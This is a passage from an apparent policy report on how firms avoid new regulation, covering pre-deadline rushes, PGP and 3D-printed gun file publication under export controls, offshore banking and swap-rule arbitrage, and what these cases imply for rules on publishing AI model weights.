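| Woodpeckers, 1984–90 | No, but owners could see the risk grow | Land without old pines | Yes, until the trees grow old | Low for commercial timber | Chance of harvest up by 6.8 percentage points |
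| Coal, 1990–94 | Yes | No, plants burn the coal | No | High for most plants | No overall rise in use |
| Open model weights | Often, though drafts change | Files last, but their value fades | Sometimes | Very low for a finished model | Too few releases to measure |

Cut-off dates for AI rules are often public, as the EU's 2025 date was, but not always. In North Carolina, a proposal was apparently enough to set off the drainage, so a rule may cause a rush even before its date is final.

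Model weights do not wear out, but a model loses commercial value within months as better ones appear. A haulage company can buy several years' worth of trucks before a deadline, whereas a developer can publish only the models it already has, and its next model will fall under the new rule. Publishing early therefore benefits a developer for less time than buying early benefits a haulage company, unless the rule is a ban that would stop the developer from publishing at all.

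Many AI rules exempt early releases only partially. The EU, for example, gives them until 2027 to comply, whereas a truck bought in 2006 could keep its old engine for good. The difference matters less for published weights, because nobody can recall them when the extra time runs out.

Developers differ most in how much they would lose by acting early. A company with a finished model that it already planned to publish is like a timber owner whose pines are ready to cut. Lueck and Michael note that the best age for harvesting southern pine commercially varies little, between 30 and 35 years, so such an owner loses almost nothing by cutting somewhat early. A company that sells access to its model is more like a power plant tied to long-term contracts, because acting early would disrupt its main business.

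### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Buyers can rush to order only so many trucks before a new rule, because they must pay for each one, find a driver and keep it busy. A developer can publish weights without a buyer, and one upload can supply any number of users.

Early weight releases also differ from early truck purchases in how long the harm lasts. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, companies that buy extra trucks before a deadline buy fewer afterwards, and the extra trucks push some of the oldest and dirtiest ones into early retirement. The added pollution ends when the early trucks are scrapped. Published weights are not retired in this way, so a drop in releases after the deadline would not make up for an early one.

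For the same reason, the number of early releases is a poor measure of the danger. Each extra truck adds a little pollution, so the effect of 31,000 of them depends mostly on their number. But a single release of a model with dangerous abilities could matter more than twenty ordinary releases, even though a count would show no rush.

Researchers would also struggle to detect a rush among AI developers. The truck studies had decades of monthly figures, averaging about 14,000 sales a month, and still reached different conclusions about whether a rush had happened. Only a few companies publish the most capable open models, each only a few times a year. However, officials can watch a few companies more easily than thousands of landowners or truck buyers, and can ask each one about its plans before a deadline.

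## Encryption and gun files: publishing as a way out of export control

A published file lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. American export control has dealt with such files since the early 1990s, first with encryption software and later with designs for printable guns. In both cases people put files online, the government objected, and the files stayed available. Officials exempted published encryption code in 2000, but a 2020 rule took that protection away from printable-gun files.

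### Zimmermann's race to publish PGP

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts e-mail with public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which other people use to lock messages, and keeps a second key that unlocks them. This lets strangers write to each other privately without first agreeing on a secret.

The US Senate was then considering a counter-terrorism bill, reproduced in *Senate Bill 266*, a page kept by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). One sentence stated the "sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment should ensure that their systems "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony*, Zimmermann (1996) conceded that such a resolution was not binding, but argued that as real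 law it would have forced manufacturers to build "trap doors" into their products.

In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) describes "a race against time" to release PGP before publishing such software became illegal. He gave it away to try to stop the government from suppressing the technology later. According to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*, Zimmermann worked day and night for months, dropped half-formed plans to build a business on the program, and later recalled a need to "change the facts on the ground".

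Zimmermann also wanted many people to use PGP, not just to have copies of it. His essay *Why I Wrote PGP* (Nakamoto Institute) compares encryption to envelopes. If only a few people sealed their letters, the authorities would suspect them, but sealing a letter raises no suspicion when everyone does it. Widespread use would also have made a later ban more unpopular.

The haste reduced the program's quality. The first version used a cipher of Zimmermann's own design, and within months the cryptographer Eli Biham pointed out serious weaknesses in it. Later versions used a stronger cipher. Zimmermann admits in his preface that the conditions of PGP's development led to expedient code, which later contributors had to work around. Programmers could repair PGP after its release because users had good reason to install the better version, but someone who wants to misuse an AI model has no reason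 to replace it with a safer one.

The Senate dropped the sentence shortly after PGP appeared, and Zimmermann credits protests by civil liberties groups. Congress has never banned Americans from publishing encryption software for use in the United States. The rule Zimmermann rushed to escape was not binding and had no start date. By the earlier calculation, publishing at once still made sense, because he had little income to lose and thought, wrongly, that a ban was likely.

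Patent law did not stop PGP either. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, the company that controlled patents on the mathematics PGP used, had refused Zimmermann a free licence. *Cypher Wars*, a 1994 Wired article, describes how Bidzos pressed CompuServe, America Online and universities to remove the program. Some copies came down, but PGP was already too widespread to contain.

### Why a disk was a munition and a book was not

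PGP escaped a future ban, but existing export rules already covered it. The State Department kept a Munitions List of items that nobody could export without a licence. Most were weapons, but the list included encryption software, and officials rarely licensed software that the government could not easily break.

An exporter could ask the department to rule that an item was outside its control. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a computer must translate before the program can run. The department cleared the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition. It reasoned that someone could easily turn the files into a working program, while a reader of the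 book would first have to type or scan the code.

The government kept this distinction after President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Commerce's export rules normally don't cover published software, but Commerce made an exception for encryption. A printed listing was not controlled, but the same listing in electronic form was, even if its author had posted it for anyone to read. The stated reason is that encryption software is controlled for its "functional capacity" and not for its informational value. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, still reprints the note giving this reason.

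US Customs agents began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 because PGP had spread overseas. He had released the program inside the United States, where friends and strangers passed it on, so prosecutors would have had difficulty proving a deliberate export. They closed the case in January 1996 without charges and without giving a reason. Publishing early had left Zimmermann under threat of prosecution for almost three years and in need of a team of lawyers, but the copies were already out before the investigation began.

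The investigation also seems to have helped PGP spread. In a November 1994 preface, Zimmermann wrote that the case had given the program a "forbidden" flavour that made it more popular. By then some of the work had moved out of prosecutors' reach, to programmers such as Branko Lankester in the Netherlands and Peter Gutmann in New Zealand, who contributed to later versions. The preface left out Hal Finney, an American contributor, because naming him in 1994 would not have been safe, according to a later footnote.

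Zimmermann then used the distinction between print and disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book that readers could scan back into a computer. Zimmermann expected the government to find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. In 1997 the company he had founded printed the code of a newer version in volumes totalling thousands of pages. The Norwegian student Ståle Schumacher organised volunteers in Europe, who scanned the pages and released an international edition. The route was lawful because nobody had exported the software electronically.

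Model weights are too long to print as a book. With each parameter written as four characters and 5,000 characters on a page, a model with 100 billion parameters would fill 80 million pages. A developer would need to print the weights only if the law controlled electronic publication, so an exemption for published weights matters more than the exemption for books did.

### Companies that built encryption abroad

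The export controls failed to contain Zimmermann's free program, but they weakened commercial software. Most software companies could not do what he did, because they sold their programs, so they complied and shipped products with weaker encryption overseas. Netscape's international web browser used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, while its American version used 128-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers at a research institute to find one of the 40-bit keys in eight days. Some servers still accepted export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited them.

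Other companies looked for strong encryption from abroad. They could not simply send their own engineers, because the rules also covered help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text warns that technical assistance meant to aid foreign encryption work may need authorisation even when the algorithm itself is public. Three firms tried different ways around this:

- Sun Microsystems announced in 1997 that it would sell encryption software written by Elvis+, a Moscow company. Commerce officials then looked into whether Sun had given technical help.
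- Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced in 1998 that its Dutch subsidiary would sell a strong version of PGP. A Swiss firm, cnlab Software, had developed it from the printed books.
- RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a popular free encryption library.

In each case the company relied on foreign talent or already public material, and kept its American staff away from the work. An AI company that wanted to avoid a similar rule through a foreign subsidiary could not train a model in California and have the subsidiary upload it. The subsidiary would need its own researchers and computing power, which would be expensive, unless the parent had already published something for it to build on.

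### Three lawsuits over code as speech

Three Americans sued, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring authors to get a licence before posting it therefore breaches the First Amendment.

Karn sued over the disk, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. The judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it, and that national security justified the restriction. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back because the controls had moved to the Commerce Department.

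Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a common tool for checking that data has not changed, into an encryption system. Export rules did not restrict hash functions, so Snuffle showed how little code it could take to turn uncontrolled mathematics into something controlled. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department for permission to publish it, and the department told him it was a munition. Zimmermann supported Bernstein's lawsuit with a declaration, which EFF hosts, repeating the account of PGP's origin.

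Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion with too little review by courts. In September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The rules changed before that hearing took place, and Bernstein's later challenge to the new rules failed without a ruling on the main question.

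Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of the course textbook freely but needed a licence to export its programs in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. It did not decide whether the licensing rule was constitutional, because the government had just rewritten the rule.

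*Junger* is therefore the firmest of the three precedents. It holds that code is protected speech, but it also accepts that the government may regulate code for what it does if the regulation is narrow enough. No appeals court ruling striking down the encryption controls still stands. All three cases also concerned short programs that experts read and discuss. Nobody reads a hundred billion weights the way a musician reads a score, which is one reason lawyers still disagree about whether weights are speech.

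### The 2000 rule and what caused it

The Clinton administration announced a new policy in September 1999 and put it into effect in January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. People who published source code openly needed no review and only had to send the Commerce Department a copy or an internet address by the time they posted it. Commerce dropped this notice requirement for most published code in 2021.

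PGP was available around the world within a year of its release, yet the government went on controlling electronic source code for more than eight years. Early publication gave individuals strong encryption at once, but it did not persuade officials to change the rule. The dates therefore only partly support the account, sometimes given, that PGP won this exemption by spreading everywhere and making the controls pointless.

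| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Early publication | PGP was free and used worldwide from the early 1990s | Controls lasted until 2000 |
| Foreign supply | In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries | Foreign products existed throughout the 1990s |
| Commercial lobbying | Relief came in stages for banks, subsidiaries of American firms and then retail software; more than half of the House cosponsored a bill to end most controls | Large firms kept their source code secret and had little need of an exemption for publishing it |
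| Litigation | The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein four months before the announcement | The ruling covered source code, not the retail products that most firms sold |

Foreign supply and lobbying best explain the relief for retail products. The two probably worked together, since companies could argue that the controls were costing them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. Litigation better explains the separate treatment of source code, because the Ninth Circuit had just ruled that the government could not license source code in that way. These explanations are inferred from the timing and content of the changes, and officials may have had other reasons.

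This history suggests that an AI developer can put one model beyond regulators' control by publishing it early, but is unlikely to defeat a rule without help from competitors and customers. Open-weight developers already have both kinds of help, from strong Chinese models and from the companies that signed the July 2026 open letter. But foreign alternatives were easier to create in encryption. According to Zimmermann, PGP used the best algorithms in the open academic literature, so a few skilled programmers in any country could have written something similar. Only a few companies outside the United States can afford to train a leading AI model.

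The risks also differ. Encryption mainly protects its users, and its drawback for the public is that police and intelligence agencies lose access to some messages. A model with strong hacking skills can be used to attack people who never downloaded it. The good outcome of PGP's release is therefore weak evidence that a similar release of weights would turn out well.

### Printable guns and the takedown letter

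On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a non-profit group in Austin, Texas, posted the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fired standard handgun ammunition (Snopes, 2018). A 3D printer could make every part except the firing pin, which was an ordinary nail.

Three days later the State Department wrote to the group's founder, Cody Wilson, asking him to remove the Liberator files and those for nine other gun parts. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, a law journal note, explains the department's theory that the files were "technical data" about items on the Munitions List, so sharing them publicly could be an unlicensed export. The Digital Media Law Project's *3D Printed Guns and the First Amendment* notes that although officials phrased the letter as a request, Wilson would probably have faced penalties for refusing.

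Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down* quotes Wilson as saying that removing the files from public access "might be an impossible standard". Wilson told Popular Science (2013) "we win", since copies remained on a file host in New Zealand and on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Gizmodo expected the letter to make the files more popular, as the investigation had with PGP.

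The department said the existing rule already applied to Defense Distributed's files, so the group was not rushing to publish before a new rule took effect. It benefited because officials learned of the files only when everyone else did. Whether a publisher rushes to beat a start date or publishes without notice, the regulator is left with an order that binds only the publisher.

The State Department could object because its export rules define public information more narrowly than the Commerce Department's do, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. Under the State Department's rules, information counts as public only if it comes out through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research. Commerce's rules generally also include any website open to the public without limits on further sharing. The same upload could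 therefore be free of control under Commerce's rules and unlawful under the State Department's.

Wilson's group sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let it post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the group's harm from waiting would be temporary, while posted files could never be withdrawn. Courts might reason the same way when deciding whether to block an imminent release of weights. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the files go online. They were back online for a few days before a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement in a suit by several states.

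In January 2020 a new rule moved many ordinary firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's, where the broad exemption for published material would have covered the gun files. Commerce therefore wrote an exception requiring a licence to post online any file that is ready for a printer or other machine to make a gun, or its frame or receiver. Court challenges kept this part of the rule from taking effect until 2021. Defense Distributed turned to supplying files to people in the United States after checking who they were, because a transfer within the country is not an export.

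The 2020 rule shows that lawmakers can take a narrow class of files out of a publication exemption without ending the exemption. It probably does little to stop the spread of the Liberator, since the 2013 copies still circulate. It mainly affects new designs and publishers that can be identified and located.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States first tried to control the export of model weights on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would normally refuse licences for destinations outside the United States and 18 allies. The rule exempted published weights, whereas the government had earlier controlled electronic encryption code even when its author had published it.

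| Material | In print | Posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code before 2000 | Free | Licence needed |
| Encryption source code after 2000 | Free | Free, at first with notice to Commerce |
| Machine-ready gun files under the 2020 rule | Free if published | Licence needed |
| Weights above 10^26 operations under the Diffusion Rule | Impractical | Free |

A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assured developers that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. A clause in the security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave the same assurance for weights, data and code.

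The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption by saying that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits to small research groups and companies outweighed the risks "for now". It promised to keep watching the risks, which a developer could read as a sign that the exemption might not last.

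Suppose a developer had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a bank in Brazil wanted to run it on its own machines. If the developer kept the weights secret, the rule required it to apply for a licence, and it could expect a refusal. If it published the weights, it needed no licence, and the bank could download them, as could the hostile governments that the rule aimed to keep out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that such provisions made the control on weights "largely symbolic".

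The exemption was still a weak reason to publish, because the rule put no new limits on hosted access. A closed developer could sell the Brazilian bank access to its model without sending it the weights. Only a company that needed to install its model on foreign customers' own machines would have gained much from publishing, and it would have lost exclusive control of the model. China's draft export controls of October 2026 create a similar choice.

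Moving abroad would not have helped a closed developer much, because under the rule the United States also claimed authority over closed weights trained in other countries on chips that American controls covered. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), few closed models above the threshold anywhere would have fallen outside the rule, though the law firm doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the claim or submit to it. A foreign developer could have avoided the rule by publishing its weights.

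### A threshold that rose with the best open model

The rule's second exemption covered closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free. Officials would estimate how many operations a developer would need to train a model that matched the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt.

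| Operations needed to match the best open model | Closed weights that need an export licence |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 and above |
| 10^27 | 10^27 and above |

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. One company's release could therefore have freed its competitors' weights for export. If an American or Chinese developer had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been free of the control that day. A company with several closed models could have published its second best to export the weaker ones freely.

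The main complaint about the encryption controls had been that they covered what was already public, and the exemption kept the rule from doing the same. But it meant that the control on a closed model would usually be temporary. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, as UK AISI estimated for hacking skill, a licence requirement would lapse about that long after a leading model's launch. The delay might still be worthwhile, since defenders could use it to prepare.

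The test would have been hard to apply. The number of operations needed to match a model falls as training methods improve, and developers differ in efficiency, so two experts could give different figures for the same open model. Companies could classify their own models or ask for an official opinion. The estimate also affected people who adapted an open model, because their version stayed exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

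Nobody learned how developers would have responded to the Diffusion Rule. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saying that every existing model was below the threshold. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the text was still in the regulations at that point, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. When the government next used export control against AI models, in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, it restricted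 hosted access, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted.

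## Finance: moving business to another country or affiliate

Export rules made American software companies keep their own engineers out of encryption work abroad. Banks have often found it easier to move business abroad. A bank can sign a contract through a foreign subsidiary, and lighter rules may then apply even though the same traders deal with the same customer. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a model from abroad or through an affiliate.

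### Dollar deposits in London

From 1933, federal law barred American banks from paying interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and required the Federal Reserve to limit the interest on other deposits. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), the limits had little effect while interest rates were low, but often fell below market rates as those rates rose in the late 1960s and 1970s.

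Regulation Q's interest-rate limits covered deposits in the United States, so a bank in London could pay any rate on dollar deposits. Bankers called these offshore deposits Eurodollars. According to the Boston Fed's *Competition & Opportunity*, the market began in the mid-1950s, when Soviet banks feared that the US government would seize their dollars and arranged to hold them in London and Paris. Regulation Q, a US rule, later gave other depositors a reason to follow, which brought London more business. The American banker Walter Wriston recalled in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (Wriston 2007) that the Bank of England left the Eurodollar market alone even when Britain put controls on its own currency.

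The Boston Fed credits the Eurodollar market with helping to end the interest limits, which Congress voted in 1980 to phase out. High inflation probably mattered as much, since it made the limits costly for savers at home. The change took decades, as it did when foreign supply weakened an American rule on encryption.

### BCCI and consolidated supervision

Regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in July 1991, after its auditors reported large-scale fraud. Hong Kong's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor* describes a Luxembourg holding company that owned two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, and also owned the Hong Kong bank directly. BCCI ran much of its business from London. Each country's supervisor could examine the part in its own territory, but no supervisor was responsible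 for the whole group.

In October 1992, the British government reported the conclusions of Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry into BCCI to Parliament (Hansard 1992). Bingham blamed the criminals who ran the fraud, but also found that the Bank of England had relied for too long on the Luxembourg authorities to take the lead. In the United States, BCCI secretly controlled a group of banks through another company. The Federal Reserve received allegations of this in late 1988 and reviewed that company's finances in January 1989, but BCCI's representatives denied any link and the records then available did not disprove their denial.

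The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading economies, responded in July 1992 with four minimum standards. BIS's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* restates them. A capable home authority should supervise every international bank on a consolidated basis, examining the risks of the whole banking group together, including its foreign subsidiaries. Both the home and the host country should consent before a bank opens abroad. The home authority should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. If a host country finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

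The last standard helps enforce the others, because a bank that chooses a home country with lax supervision may lose access to other markets. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards were hard to implement and left gaps that banks could exploit. In 1996, supervisors were still planning a survey of how far countries had overcome the obstacles to consolidated supervision.

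A government could borrow the idea by treating a group of AI companies as one developer, wherever its subsidiaries are. But refusing entry works less well against a model than against a foreign bank, which needs a licence, an office and access to the payment system. A foreign developer only needs to put the model's files on a website that people can reach.

### The post-2010 rules on swaps

In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments. Suppose a city has borrowed $100 million at a rate that follows the market. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 4% a year on that sum and to receive the market rate in return. If the market rate rises to 6%, the bank owes the city the difference, $2 million a year, and the city's borrowing still costs 4%. The city and the bank never exchange the $100 million itself, called the notional value, so market totals that add up notional values greatly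 overstate the money at risk.

Trades made abroad can still create large risks at home. In 2008 the American insurer AIG nearly failed because of trades made by its London office, and taxpayers supported it with $182 billion. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required dealers to trade the most common swaps on open platforms and pass them through clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and collect collateral. The legal scholar Beylin cites an estimate that clearing a $1 trillion position in ten-year swaps and holding it for two years costs more than $400 million. Open platforms also threatened dealers' profits by exposing them to more competition.

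*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, traced how the largest American banks avoided many of these costs. Congress had written a vague 17-word clause that applied the new rules to overseas activities only if those activities had a "direct and significant connection" with American commerce or an effect on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, had to decide what that meant.

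In July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance that covered foreign affiliates if an American parent guaranteed their swaps. Nearly every contract then had such a guarantee, a promise that the parent in New York would pay if the affiliate could not. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, therefore saw the test as a good way to cover the banks' worldwide business. But a footnote defined a guarantee as an explicit promise of financial support, and banks reasoned that they could delete the promise and leave the rest of the contract unchanged.

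A former bank official told Levinson that the banks' lead lawyer, Edward Rosen, had raised the idea on a call in 2012, before the guidance was final. Rosen said it came up only afterwards. Either way, banks were already looking for ways to move business abroad. In March 2012, Goldman Sachs had asked clients for permission to move their swaps between its affiliates whenever it chose. A month before the first rules took effect, Reuters' *Wall Street finds a foreign detour around U.S. derivatives rules* reported that banks were advising foreign customers to route trades through overseas units. In August 2013, the dealers' trade association, ISDA, circulated standard wording for removing guarantees.

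An American bank's London affiliate could then trade with a German bank outside most of the American rules, because neither side was American and no American parent had guaranteed the trade. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes one large bank that removed the guarantees between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers. A lawyer quoted by Levinson estimated that the five largest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. Bank of America told clients that its London affiliate would handle all swaps in euros and sterling from November 25, 2014.

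Between January 2013 and August 2014, American banks' recorded monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest rate swaps fell from more than $1 trillion to $125 billion. The banks were trading as much as before, but the data now counted their London affiliates as European.

### Who still bore the risk

ISDA defended the banks in *Summer Reading* (2015), a reply to the Reuters investigation. It stressed that trades with American counterparties still had to comply with Dodd-Frank, wherever the bank recorded them, and that clearing houses handled about 75% of interest rate derivatives worldwide. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a banking lobby, told its members to argue that removing guarantees reduced the risk passed to the United States. That is true on paper, since the parent would have no legal duty to rescue the affiliate.

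Critics doubted that a parent would let a major affiliate fail. Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told Levinson that in a crisis the losses almost always lead back to the big banks at home. The parent also owned the affiliate's shares, so the affiliate's losses would hurt it even if it refused to pay the affiliate's debts.

If customers had thought the London affiliates were much weaker without a guarantee, they would probably have demanded better terms, but investors said the prices they paid hardly changed. Customers may have expected the parent to pay anyway, or they may have had little choice. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

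### The CFTC's later changes

In July 2014 the CFTC wrote to the five banks asking about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In June 2015 the CFTC proposed a rule on collateral for swaps that do not pass through a clearing house, and it adopted the rule the next year. The rule also covered foreign affiliates whose accounts an American parent includes in its own, with or without a guarantee. A bank could not avoid this accounting test by removing the guarantee from its contracts, but the test applied to only part of the swaps rules.

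The CFTC voted three to two on July 23, 2020, to replace much of the 2013 guidance (Cleary Gottlieb, *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules*, 2020). A guarantee now exists only if the other side has "explicit recourse" to an American person, meaning a legal right to claim payment from them (Mondaq, *CFTC Adopts New Cross-Border Rules for SDs and MSPs*). The 2013 guidance had also counted some looser promises, such as a parent's commitment to keep its affiliate supplied with cash. One objection, in a dissent published by the CFTC, was that banks could now arrange financing that brought the risk back to the American parent without triggering the rules.

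The 2020 rule also created the "significant risk subsidiary", a category of large foreign subsidiaries that are covered even without a guarantee. But Tarbert explained in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* that the category excludes any subsidiary whose parent group the Federal Reserve supervises as a whole, which is called consolidated supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises all five banks in the Reuters investigation this way, so the new category does not cover their London affiliates. The CFTC relied on consolidated supervision to control the risk. That may help keep a bank solvent, but it does not make the bank's affiliates trade on open platforms.

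Some older contracts also received extra time. DLA Piper's *CFTC Final Cross-Border Rule Replaces Cross-Border Guidance* (2020) notes that, until December 31, 2027, firms may rely on what their trading partners told them about guarantees before the rule took effect.

### How much business moved

*Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues, 2021) measured the shift with Federal Reserve data on the foreign subsidiaries of the same five banks. It scored 18 countries and the European Union from 0 to 5 by the number of agreed swap reforms each had fully adopted, then compared the scores with the share of each bank's interest rate swaps held there.

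By the end of 2015, the five banks' foreign subsidiaries held swaps with a notional value of more than $45 trillion. Citigroup moved the most, going from almost no swaps abroad in 2010 to more than 60% of its total. For each additional reform a country adopted, its share of a bank's swaps was 11 percentage points lower in the simplest calculation and 3 points lower in the most cautious one. These differences exceed the average share per country, 2.2%, because a few countries held most of the swaps and the calculation gave more weight to larger subsidiaries. Rules on clearing, which were among the most expensive, had the most consistent effect. Some business had returned by 2019, as other countries caught up with the American rules.

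Beylin found that only some of the trading moved. In American data, trading between dealers fell by nearly half after the rules began, but sales of swaps to customers did not decline. American rules apply if either side is American, so a bank that moves to London still has to comply when it serves a customer in Ohio. The customer would have to move as well, and few would do so to escape rules that partly protect them.

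### Evidence from bank lending and acquisitions

Regulatory arbitrage in banking goes well beyond swaps. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They measured regulation with three worldwide surveys of supervisors and controlled for income, distance, language and the quality of legal institutions. Banks' foreign claims grew by 2.9% a year for the average pair of countries. Other things being equal, growth was 2.25 percentage points higher in the country with the fewest limits on banks' activities than in the one with the most. Stricter capital rules, which make banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money, had a similar effect to tighter limits on activities. Money left countries with strict rules faster and entered them more slowly.

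Houston and colleagues acknowledge that causation might run the other way, since a government may change its rules in response to flows of money. They tried to rule this out by following changes within each country and by using features such as latitude to predict that country's regulation. The results held, but these methods cannot fully rule out reverse causation.

They also found that light regulation attracted much more money where property rights and creditors' rights were strong. Banks wanted both fewer rules and courts that would enforce their loans, which limits any race to the bottom. An AI developer that publishes weights for free has no loans to collect, so weak courts would matter less to it.

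Ongena, Popov and Udell asked whether banks from strictly regulated countries take more risk abroad. In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), they studied 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, where Western banks own much of the banking system. They could not see which bank had refused which firm, so they compared towns according to the banks with branches there. In the Czech Republic, for example, they could compare towns dominated by a Belgian bank's subsidiary with towns dominated by an Austrian bank's.

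Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home lent more readily to risky firms abroad. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. But banks from countries that made it easy for competitors to enter the market also had lower lending standards abroad, so strict rules alone do not explain the pattern. All three effects were stronger when home supervisors were less efficient. In an earlier draft, *Ongena and colleagues* suggested that rules that reduce profits at home may push banks to seek them elsewhere, but they did not test this directly.

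Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada reached a more benign conclusion about bank takeovers, summarised in Taboada's *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (2015). In 7,297 domestic and 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012, they found that cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules, which is consistent with regulatory arbitrage. But share prices of the banks they bought rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter, and buyers did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. Karolyi and Taboada infer that some buyers were escaping needlessly costly rules, or bringing better supervision with them.

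However, share prices measure what shareholders expect to gain, and shareholders can also gain from risks that taxpayers would bear. The study is therefore better evidence that companies move for varied reasons than that their moves are harmless.

### Control, guarantee and effect

Financial regulators have used three kinds of test to decide whether a foreign company falls under their rules, and each would work differently for a model's weights.

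| Test | Example in finance | How companies avoided it | Use for published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Consolidated supervision of a whole banking group | BCCI hid its ownership of American banks | Good for subsidiaries, but no help with independent partners |
| Guarantee | 2013 guidance on swaps backed by an American parent | Banks deleted the guarantee | Little, because nobody guarantees a free model; funding and computing power are closer equivalents |
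| Effect | "Direct and significant connection" with American commerce | Banks lobbied for a narrow reading | Covers almost any powerful model, but is hard to enforce abroad |

A control test depends on a careful definition. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's affiliate clause omits a directly owned subsidiary. Banks' use of a footnote suggests that well-advised companies would notice the omission.

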